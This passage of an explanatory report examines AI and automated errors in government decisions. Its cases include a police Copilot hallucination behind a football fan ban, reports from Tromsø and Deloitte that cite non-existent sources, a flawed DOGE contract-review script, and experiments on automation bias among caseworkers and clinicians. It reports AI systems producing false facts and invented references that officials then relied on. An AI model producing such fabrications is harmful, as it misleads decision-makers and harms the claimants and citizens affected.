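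The match may have influenced the police themselves earlier. Mike O'Hara, an assistant chief constable, told MPs that staff had mentioned it at the first planning meeting, when the force still expected to admit Maccabi fans. If his account is right, nobody had searched for the match to justify a ban. But O'Hara was not yet in command then, and in the same answer he wrongly denied that anyone had used AI.

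Other evidence suggests that Copilot was not decisive. The police had already told the group on 7 October that they preferred to exclude away fans, and their spoken briefing on the day of the decision did not repeat the errors in the letter. They also had grounds for concern, including intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves against the visitors. At least one error seems to have come from a person. Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris, while the chief constable described the figure as a professional assumption.

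Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits existing beliefs, and the committee agreed. This is the most convincing explanation of the errors as a group, because nearly all of them made the Maccabi fans look more dangerous. Copilot seems to have supplied false material to officers who were little inclined to question it. The evidence does not show that they would have decided differently without it.

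### What the chief constable told MPs

Craig Guildford, the chief constable, gave the committee two wrong explanations of where the West Ham match came from. On 1 December he attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it had come from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said "We do not use AI" and that an officer had simply googled the previous match. Six days later he wrote to correct this, saying he had only just learned that the match "arose as result of a use of Microsoft Copilot" (quoted in Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision to ban Maccabi*).

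In a letter of 14 January, Cooke wrote that a member of the force had told inspectors the error was "an AI hallucination". The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she no longer had confidence in Guildford, who has since retired.

The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not misled it on purpose. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and people in the force had disclosed it internally by 6 January, but nobody had told him. He had relied on a briefing note without finding out where its contents came from, much as his officers had with the match. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" because MPs had asked him about AI more than a month earlier.

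In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff, three of the five for possible gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. The IOPC has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer. In its announcement, the IOPC wrote that the report of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, which is hard to reconcile with the date of the decision unless it meant the later reconsideration.

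West Midlands Police has stopped using AI for similar intelligence work. The inspectorate's final report recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare any use of AI and always have a person verify the output, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

### Other routes into official decisions

David Reed, an MP, told the Commons that to his knowledge this was the first time a public body had used an AI hallucination to make a decision. There were earlier cases, though some have a weaker link to a decision.

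In 2025, the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø proposed closing several schools and supported the plan with a report that staff had written with the help of AI. The broadcaster NRK reported that 11 of the report's 18 sources did not exist. The municipality apologised and halted the process. The false references had made a contested proposal look as though research supported it. Journalists found them because the report was public and anyone can check whether a cited source exists.

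The consultancy Deloitte made similar mistakes in a report on the computer system that penalises Australian jobseekers who miss their obligations. Australia's employment department had commissioned the report for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a judgment in a Robodebt case. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed. That may be reasonable if the recommendations came from Deloitte's own examination of the system, but an outsider still had to check a report that the department had paid for as independent assurance.

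In early 2025, an engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that used a language model to pick out contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and reported that the program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The program also had the model judge which services the department could perform itself, but gave it no information about the department's staff. The program marked more than 2,000 contracts as suitable for cancellation.

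ProPublica confirmed that the department cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list. The department said its staff had reviewed the decisions, so the list alone does not prove that the model caused any particular cancellation. But the design made errors almost inevitable. A better model would probably have misread fewer values, but it still could not have used information from pages it never received.

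According to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), the Independent Office for Police Conduct is investigating an allegation, so far unproven, that a senior detective in Derbyshire, England, used Copilot to decide matters in criminal cases.

### Errors in a chain of twenty steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using the result of each step in the next. To assess a benefit claim, it might open the file, extract the earnings, find the current rule, calculate the award and draft the letter. Suppose such a task takes 20 steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and nobody corrects anything:

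chance that the whole task is right = 0.98^20 ≈ 67%

One claim in three contains an error, even though each step looks very reliable. With 50 steps, the chance that every step is right falls to 36%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that every claim is equally difficult, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that 90% of claims are ordinary, with each step right 99.5% of the time, and that 10% are unusual, with each step right only 84.5% of the time. The average accuracy per step is still 98%, but the results are very different.

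| Type of claim | Share of claims | Each step right | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Unusual | 10% | 84.5% | 3% |
| All claims | 100% | 98% | 82% |

The agency gets more claims right than the simple calculation predicts, because the errors cluster in fewer files. But almost everyone with an unusual claim has a mistake in their file. An agency that tested its agent mainly on ordinary claims would probably not notice these mistakes.

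Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models were more likely to err when the text they were working from contained their own earlier errors. Models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided this. Follow-on errors do not change the 67%, because the task has already gone wrong by then, but they make the final result worse and the original mistake harder to trace.

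Many agents now check their own work. This can make the result much better if they fix wrong steps, or much worse if they change steps that were right. The next table again uses the example of 20 equally difficult steps, each right 98% of the time before checking.

| Wrong steps repaired | Right steps spoiled | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 67% |
| 80% | None | 92% |
| 80% | 1% | 76% |
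| 40% | 1% | 64% |

In the last row, the check adds more errors than it fixes. Right steps outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so if the check spoils 1% of the right steps, that cancels out fixing almost half of the wrong ones.

Early models often made their answers worse when they reviewed them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without outside help, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. Current models are much better at catching their mistakes. Coding agents complete jobs with hundreds of steps, which would be nearly impossible without correction. Even if each step were 98% reliable, a 200-step job would succeed only about 2% of the time. Coding agents have a great advantage, though, because they can run the program to see whether it works.

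An agent that assesses claims or compiles a police briefing rarely gets such a clear signal, but it can check a statement against a source that wasn't used to produce it, such as a payslip or a list of fixtures. Rereading the West Midlands report for consistency would probably not have exposed the error about the West Ham match, because nothing else in the report contradicted it. Looking up Maccabi's results for November 2023 would have shown a different opponent.

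## Why human reviewers miss the errors

Agencies often defend an automated system by saying that a person makes the final decision. Robert Orifici, a technology official at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), told a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences*. Having an employee decide protects veterans only if that employee can tell when the software is wrong.

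Many reviewers can't catch errors because they lack the knowledge, evidence, time or authority that expert checking requires. HMRC's temporary staff, for instance, could not interpret payroll records. Other reviewers could catch an error but accept the system's output anyway, a tendency called automation bias. Warning staff not to trust computers might reduce this bias, but it won't help an official who has nothing to compare the output with.

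### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own knowledge. It can lead an official to act on a wrong output, such as a mistaken recommendation to refuse a claim. It can also lead an official to miss a problem the software didn't flag, such as a false claim that a fraud model has passed.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not believe it.

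More reliable software can make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people accepted more wrong outputs from automation that was consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, because checking a consistently accurate system takes effort and rarely finds an error.

Suppose an agency's software is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch half of the errors, so 5% of decisions are wrong. The agency then improves the software until it is wrong in only 2% of cases. Errors are now rare, and the reviewers catch only one in ten of them. The share of wrong decisions falls to 1.8%. Claimants as a group are much better off, but the reviewers contribute almost nothing, and someone with an unusual case can no longer rely on them.

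### An experiment with 125 caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful experiment on benefits work and language models. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the food benefit, without looking anything up. The questions were difficult because their topics came from mistakes that auditors find in real SNAP cases. Random guessing would have scored 20% to 25%.

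The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without help and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. They had collected the suggestions beforehand from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and experts had checked which were right. The researchers could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100% by choosing which suggestions to show, so the results are still useful even though both models are old.

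| Chatbot's accuracy | Average within the group | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 63% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 87% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 98% | 51 | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, and the worst raised it by 8. But caseworkers in every group would have scored higher if they had always copied the chatbot's answer. The gap between their accuracy and the chatbot's was widest for the best chatbots, because caseworkers kept rejecting correct suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

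Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had shown anyone a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot got 38% right. Those who saw a wrong suggestion got 18.5% right according to the paper's chart, or about 20% based on the 18-point fall reported in its text. Either figure is no better than random guessing.

The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it did not depend significantly on its quality. They spent about as long on each question as the people without a chatbot (a median of 37 seconds, compared with 38), although they had more to read, so they probably did little extra thinking about whether the suggestions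 were right.

Gosciak and colleagues conclude that caseworkers not using correct advice will be the larger problem as chatbots improve. Their figures support this if the aim is a high average score. Suppose a chatbot is right on 85 of 100 questions like these 35. Caseworkers using it would correctly answer only about 3 of the 15 questions it got wrong, and would wrongly answer about 23 of the 85 it got right. They would get about 65 right in total, compared with 85 for the chatbot alone.

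This result suggests that human review is a poor way to catch a language model's mistakes, but the caseworkers in the experiment do not decide claims, and they cover many programmes besides SNAP. State officials who assess applications know the rules better. They can also check the policy manual at work, whereas the suggestions in the experiment gave no citations for a careful reader to follow. More than a third of the participants failed an attention check, though busy staff may be similarly inattentive.

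### When a chatbot's help breaks even

A chatbot helps on some questions and hurts on others, so its overall effect depends on how often it is right. Let n be caseworkers' accuracy with no suggestion, r their accuracy when the suggestion is right, and w their accuracy when it is wrong. If the chatbot is right on a share q of questions:

accuracy with the chatbot = q × r + (1 − q) × w

The chatbot breaks even when this equals n. Solving for q gives:

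break-even accuracy = (n − w) / (r − w)

The table applies the formula to the results of Gosciak and colleagues for the 35 questions.

| Questions | No suggestion (n) | Right suggestion (r) | Wrong suggestion (w) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All (35) | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

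On hard questions, a chatbot that is right only one time in five still helps caseworkers slightly. Without it they did about as well as chance, so wrong suggestions could do little harm. On easy questions, the chatbot must be right more than four times in five to help, because most caseworkers already knew the answer and many of them abandoned it when the chatbot suggested a wrong one.

A real chatbot could either help or hurt caseworkers on easy questions. Nava, a company that builds software for public services, had developed a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles. It answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when it had to answer without options to choose from. If it were equally accurate at every level of difficulty, the 85% figure would imply that caseworkers gain 2 points on easy questions, while the 76% figure would imply that they lose 3. On hard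 questions, they would gain more than 30 points in both cases.

The break-even figures are rough, especially the 81%, which comes from only four questions. The researchers labelled questions easy or hard by how well the unaided group did on them. Some questions probably counted as easy because that group made lucky guesses, which would make the chatbot look more harmful on easy questions and more helpful on hard ones than it was. The formula also assumes that people rely on a bad chatbot as much as on a good one. This held during the 45-question test, but caseworkers who saw the consequences of bad advice over several months might become more cautious.

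An agency can't assume that a chatbot will be more accurate on easy questions. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that the best systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail at some simpler ones. Caseworkers thought that only about half of the test resembled their daily work, so they probably get more easy questions in a normal week. If so, the average gain would be smaller than in the experiment.

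*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues), Nava's own account of the trial, reports an average improvement of 40%. This is presumably a relative increase, because the average gain was 21 points on a base of 49. The company also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access to the chatbot used it, and use declined over time. Those who used it sent an average of 14 prompts each, about one a week, which is too few for automation bias to do much harm.

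### Advice from machines and advice from people

The caseworkers might have deferred to any confident suggestion, whether it came from a person or a machine. The experiment could not test this because all the advice came from a chatbot. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested it in the Netherlands (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). They gave participants a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts and a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

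In three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, the last with 1,345 civil servants, people did not follow an algorithm's advice more than an expert's. In the second study, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

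These results are good evidence that officials trust advice equally whether it is attributed to an algorithm or an expert. But officials may trust both too much, so the results do not show that they find errors well.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to outperform both when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. The caseworkers fit this pattern, because someone who knows less about a question than the chatbot usually can't tell which of its answers to reject.

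Agencies that rely on human review often buy software for the decisions their staff find hardest. The software can help most with those decisions, but they are also the ones where staff are least able to notice its errors.

### The VA's blood-pressure summaries

In December 2021 the VA began a project at its Boise office to speed up claims from veterans whose high blood pressure had worsened. Rule-based software searched medical records for blood pressure readings and medication, then listed them on a summary sheet. An official decided how severe the condition was, which determines the monthly payment. Each sheet carried a note that the software did not check every source and that the official still had to search the rest by hand.

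VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examines 60 of the project's first 183 claims and finds duplicate, incorrect or missing evidence in 28 of the 60 summary sheets. One sheet presented oxygen levels as blood pressure and listed a blood pressure reading from 1 January 1902, almost 58 years before the veteran was born.

An attentive official would probably notice the year 1902, but could not tell from the sheet alone that a reading was missing. In another case, the sheet listed two readings from the same day, one of them high enough for a larger payment, but left out a third, lower one. The official appears to have used only the two listed readings and granted an increase that the full evidence did not support.

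The inspectors found that 16 of the 60 decisions were wrong. Some veterans received the wrong rating and others did not get an increase they were due. The inspectors mainly blame instructions from the project's managers, although the errors look like automation bias. A manager had told staff by email that a single blood pressure reading could be enough if it was consistent with the other evidence. The VA's manual required three readings at a medical examination. Officials told the inspectors that they would have decided the same claim differently outside the project.

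The VA later obtained a medical opinion that one reading was not enough. It then rechecked 35 decisions that rested on one reading and found that 27 needed correcting. An official who followed the email would have made the same mistake even with a perfect summary sheet. The missing reading is better evidence that officials relied too much on the software, and some officials told the inspectors that there was a risk of deciding claims from the sheet alone.

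The VA's internal reviewers, who checked the project, also missed errors. They examined summary sheets from 167 of the 183 claims and reported 100% accuracy, even for sheets in which the inspectors had found faults. By January 2023 a contractor had examined 37 sheets and found errors in every one. A project leader acknowledged that the internal reviewers may have been the wrong people to use because they were not experts in automation. Managers had known about problems with the sheets since January 2022, but they did not question the reported 100% accuracy.

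The internal review did not cover the decisions themselves. The VA relied on its ordinary quality checks for those, and they reached only three of the 183 claims and found no errors. If 27% of decisions were wrong, as in the inspectors' sample, three decisions picked at random would quite often all be right:

chance of finding no errors = (1 − 0.27)^3 ≈ 39%

The VA reported that claims took 25.1 days with the software, compared with 61.3 days before. This may overstate the benefit of automation, since a technology official conceded that any improvement could have come from giving these claims priority. The summary sheets also saved less work than intended, because officials reviewing claims still had to search the records themselves. They could skip that search only by trusting the sheet, despite the warning on it.

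### Faster claims and more complaints

The VA now uses software to gather evidence for many more conditions. It first piloted its Automated Decision Support tool in 2021, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VBA Uses Automation to Tackle Claims Surge, Augment Workforce*. Paul Shute, who used to direct benefits automation there, told The War Horse, a military news site, that the tool does not make the final decision on a veteran's rating. Most of the time a claim was pending was spent collecting and interpreting the evidence, and the decision itself was quick.

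An official searching a veteran's file for one fact may come across another that changes the decision. Gathering evidence is an obvious task to automate, but officials who start from a summary have fewer chances to find such facts.

The VA processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal year 2025, and its officials say automated tools have improved accuracy (GovCIO Media & Research, *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*, 2026). The department plans to expand this work, and its proposed 2027 technology budget includes $47.8 million for "Decision Intelligence and Automation", $4.7 million more than in 2026 (Government Executive, 2026).

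In November, Hogan (2026) reported in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* that some VA employees blamed a tool meant to speed up claims for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. In August, Katz (2026), in *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, had linked the push for speed to wrong decisions and long appeals that left veterans without benefits.

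The War Horse reported that the VA had processed 84% of whole claims correctly, its best rate in two years, although the rate had been below target for more than a decade. This is compatible with the accounts above, because the number of errors can rise even as accuracy improves. For example, if an agency goes from deciding 2 million claims and getting 18% wrong to deciding 3 million and getting 16% wrong, its mistakes rise from 360,000 to 480,000.

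Neither the rate nor the employees' accounts can separate the effect of the software from the effect of haste. Employees are well placed to describe the mistakes they see, but less able to judge how common those mistakes are across the department. The VA could measure the software's effect on errors by having experts recheck random samples of similar claims decided with and without the tool. Until it does, the claims that automation has improved accuracy and that it has caused errors to soar are about equally uncertain.

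### Reasons not to override

An official who suspects that an output is wrong may still have good reasons to accept it. Accepting it takes one click, while rejecting it may mean finding more evidence, writing an explanation and defending the decision to a supervisor. Colleagues will probably blame the software if the official accepts a wrong output, but the official is responsible for wrongly overriding a correct one.

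*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch city's welfare office where caseworkers use a rule-based system called Avola to help decide who is eligible for benefits. In its public register of algorithms, the city stresses that the caseworker has the final say. A legal adviser from a civil society organisation objected that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and they may have to justify each departure from Avola's recommendation in a report, which quality-control staff then check.

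The adviser described a plausible risk, but the researchers did not measure how often it occurs. Only eight people took part in their interviews and workshops, and none was a caseworker. Requiring officials to give reasons for overriding the software can also do good, because it discourages them from doing so out of prejudice or habit. But an agency that wants careful decisions could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the official agreed with the software.

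The city also doesn't know how often Avola is wrong. An official assessment of its effect on people's rights included a question about error measures, and the answer was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. A caseworker who disagrees with Avola therefore has no record of similar mistakes to point to. De Troya and colleagues say caseworkers may trust a system like this more than a statistical model because they think it simply applies the law. Robodebt is a good reason to doubt that such systems simply apply the law.

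The share of outputs that officials override is weak evidence of how well they review them. A rate of 1% could mean that the software is excellent, that the staff are too busy to look, or that they have learned not to challenge it. An agency would have to check some of the accepted outputs to know which.

### Expertise and training

Expertise helps people resist wrong advice, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. All the radiologists could see the full image. When the suggestion was right, radiologists of all experience levels did about equally well. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified only 20% of the images correctly and the most experienced 46%.

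Years in a job may be a poor measure of expertise. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, experience was only weakly related to accuracy. The participants averaged four years as caseworkers, but only 4% said they were very familiar with the test material. A caseworker can spend years helping people with food benefits and rarely deal with the rules on, say, self-employment.

General training about AI doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%, while those who received advice without errors scored 85%. The training may still have reduced the bias, since the study had no untrained group for comparison, but it did not eliminate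 it.

Kahn and colleagues are more optimistic about training. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

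On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Like the Dutch civil servants, the cadets followed the AI about as often as they followed the human adviser. They switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested.

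This difference is hard to attribute to the cadets' training. People were not assigned to West Point at random, and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also far better at the task, getting 77% of the practice images right, while the public got 52%, which is about chance. The analysis adjusts for practice scores and still finds a difference, but five practice images are a rough measure of skill.

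Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that rejecting good advice was much more common than accepting bad advice. The 45% figure is probably misleading. The number of trials they analysed is close to the number of all the easier trials with AI advice, so the figure seems to count people who had already chosen the right answer as rejecting the advice, when they actually agreed with it. The comparison of how often people followed wrong advice does not have this problem.

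### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also lose the ability to work without the software. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall, but the result is worrying because the doctors had been using the AI for only a few months.

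People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Developers who asked it to explain things learned more than those who had it write the code, so the loss is probably avoidable.

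Neither study involved benefits staff, so the findings may not apply to them. A doctor finds growths partly through practised attention, which may fade quickly without use, whereas an official can look up a forgotten rule. But the official still has to know when a rule is worth looking up, which is closer to the doctor's skill. An official who has assessed hundreds of self-employed people's accounts by hand is more likely to notice an implausible figure than one who has only confirmed the software's total.

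Agencies can lose expertise when experienced staff leave, even if the remaining staff keep their skills. Michigan laid off nearly all its fraud investigators when it introduced MiDAS, so few of the remaining staff had ever had to determine whether a claimant meant to deceive the agency. The savings from automation often come from employing fewer experienced staff or replacing them with cheaper ones. If an agency saves money this way and also promises that a person will check every decision, those checks depend on expertise it has cut.

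## Automated errors compared with officials' errors

Officials who miss a computer's errors also make their own, so a faulty system can still be better than the people it replaces. Coglianese and Lai argue that agencies should compare the system with those people on each task, rather than with perfection. If software wrongly refuses 5% of eligible claimants and officials wrongly refuse 10%, an agency that rejects the software as unreliable keeps the worse process.

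Adding officials does not necessarily reduce errors. Research that Coglianese and Lai cite suggests that groups tend to exaggerate a bias their members share, and that people put in less effort when they share responsibility. A second official who knows what the first one decided may repeat the mistake.

The same chapter cites large estimated gains from predictive models. In one study of bail, an algorithm could have cut the number of defendants jailed by up to 42% with no rise in crime. In another, a model could have increased the number of water polluters that inspectors catch by up to 600%. These estimates assume that officials act on the model's predictions, and officials often don't. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the evidence on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss court. They found that the tools have had at most modest effects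 on judges' real decisions, and that judges often override them.

The tools in use are also fairly weak. A common measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to one who did not, where 50% is no better than guessing. In studies of six pretrial tools, this chance was between 64% and 73%. Judges can use information that the tools lack, such as signs of remorse, but fatigue and a defendant's manner can also sway them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the comparisons between tools and judges as mixed.

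### How often officials are wrong

Comparing automated errors with officials' errors requires a reliable error rate for officials, but the figures cited are often misquoted. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) states that 44% of refusals in SNAP, the American food benefit, are incorrect, and that error rates in the Department of Labor's workers' compensation system are between 20% and 40%. Neither figure measures how often officials decide claims wrongly.

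The SNAP figure combines errors in decisions, notices and procedures. The decision itself was wrong in only 17% of the cases that FNS reviewed. FRAC makes the same mistake as Magesh and colleagues when it infers from the combined rate that 14 states wrongly turned away more than half of eligible people. But FRAC also gives a good reason to think 17% is too low. If an applicant misses the interview because nobody at the agency answers the phone, the state can record the refusal as correct.

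The workers' compensation figure covers federal employees injured at work. Its cited source is *Federal Workers' Compensation* (2008), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The closest match in that report is a 2006 review of six district offices. The programme's standard allowed an error rate of 20%, but in five of the offices more than 20% of the sampled payments were inaccurate or lacked supporting documents, and in one the share was 43%. In one of the five, almost all the errors were missing paperwork. The review sampled only payments on accepted claims, so it did not measure wrongful refusals.

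The Department of Labor's official estimate for the same year was 0.04% of the money paid. It came from a sample of 102 payments, in which reviewers found one overpayment, of $228, so about 1% of the sampled payments were wrong. The reviewers also relied on the files, so they could not detect someone who had gone back to work without telling the office. Some files were wrong even when the claimant had been honest. GAO found that the programme paid one man for nearly 13 years after he returned to work, although he repeatedly pointed out the mistake.

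Government Executive's *GAO* (2008) reports that a 2006 internal audit found miscalculations in 14% of sampled payments and no justification for the calculation in another 14%. These are probably the most useful figures for this programme.

Appeals provide a different measure of officials' errors. GAO's *Office of Workers’ Compensation Programs* (2002) estimates that appeal bodies reversed or sent back 25% of about 8,100 appealed decisions because of problems with the original decision or the file. They changed another 6% because the claimant supplied new evidence. The 25% does not apply to all claims, because people are more likely to appeal if they think the office made a mistake. It is also not a pure error rate for appealed claims, because an office may reach the same result when it decides a claim again.

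| Programme | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP, 2023 | 17% | Refusals, suspensions and terminations that were wrong |
| SNAP, 2025 | 10.62% | Overpayments and underpayments combined |
| Federal workers' compensation, 2006 | 14% | Sampled payments with a miscalculation |
| Federal workers' compensation, 2000–01 | 25% | Appealed decisions reversed or sent back because of problems with the decision or file |
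| Veterans' disability benefits, reported in 2002 | Over 30% | Regional decisions that the department classed as inaccurate |

The last row comes from a test of a new quality programme described in GAO's *Veterans' Benefits*. The USDA figure in the second row is the most recent of the five, and most of the others are about two decades old.

None of these rates describes officials working without computers. In the workers' compensation programme, staff errors caused about 32% of the overpayments that the office identified in 2006, while 26% arose because the payment system could not cancel a payment quickly enough. An agency that replaced its staff with software but kept that payment system would still make overpayments for the second reason. Even so, rates of 14% and 17% are high enough that software could improve on them substantially.

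### Different officials, different answers

Some decisions have no reliable list of right answers, but researchers can still measure how much officials differ. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared how often American officials and judges granted asylum to people from the same country. In Miami's immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

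These two numbers imply a minimum error rate. If the judges received similar cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83% of them (88 minus 5). If each case had one right answer, one of the two judges would have been wrong every time they disagreed:

average error rate of the two judges ≥ 83% / 2 = 41.5%

It is hard to believe that both judges were applying the law correctly, but the calculation does not show which one was wrong more often. Nor is 41.5% an estimate for asylum judges in general, because these two are an extreme pair and some of the gap could reflect differences in their cases.

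Appeals over Social Security disability benefits have a similar problem on a larger scale. About 1,500 judges hear these appeals. A study from the 1970s found wide disparities between the judges, and these persist today, according to Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*. The process is also slow. Nearly 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision. Automation could have helped many of these applicants by speeding up decisions, even without making them more accurate.

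Error rates vary among state agencies too, although the agencies administer the same federal food benefit. In FNS's 2024 table, the combined rate of wrong decisions, notices and procedures ranges from 18.40% in Idaho to more than four times that in Georgia.

### Software that checks Social Security decisions

The Social Security Administration is one of the best examples of an agency using software to reduce officials' errors. Its appeals office mapped the agency's policy into a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision. It used the tree to build a tool that guided staff through each case and recorded data such as why cases were sent back. The office found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges and their staff had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, led to the right result.

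The agency then built Insight, which checks written decisions for about 30 possible problems. It combines rules with predictive models and compares the text with the agency's records. For example, if a decision cites a regulation that applies only to people of a certain age, Insight can look up the claimant's date of birth. Appeals staff have had it since late 2017, and hearing office staff since late 2018. Insight does not recommend an outcome, and staff see an on-screen reminder to treat its alerts only as a starting point.

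This design avoids some of the problems with human review. An official who checks a computer's decision has to find an error that may not be visible on the screen, whereas Insight flags a specific problem for the official to verify. A false alarm takes a few minutes to check, but staff may stop reading alerts if they receive too many. Insight can still miss errors, and staff could become less careful if they assume that a draft without alerts is correct.

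The agency's internal studies associate Insight with better work and faster processing. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. Some of them also have an interest in the story, which is partly about innovation inside the agency. The evidence is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how many wrong refusals Insight has prevented.

The appeals office also tried a model that estimated which claimants were likely to win. The model was not very accurate, identifying 10% of cases as likely awards when the usual share was 2.5% to 3%. Its inaccuracy did little harm because the office used the scores only to choose which cases to handle first and did not show them to the people deciding the cases. The model would have been dangerous if the office had used it to grant or refuse benefits.

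### Which human process to compare with

A trial in Colorado shows how easily an agency can choose the wrong comparison. Magesh and colleagues built a language-model tool for officials who decide unemployment claims. It suggests topics to ask the worker or employer about and drafts the questions, which the official can edit. Eight officials drafted questions for old claims in which the worker had quit, using the tool in alternate weeks. The state's quality reviewers then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing which had been written with the tool.

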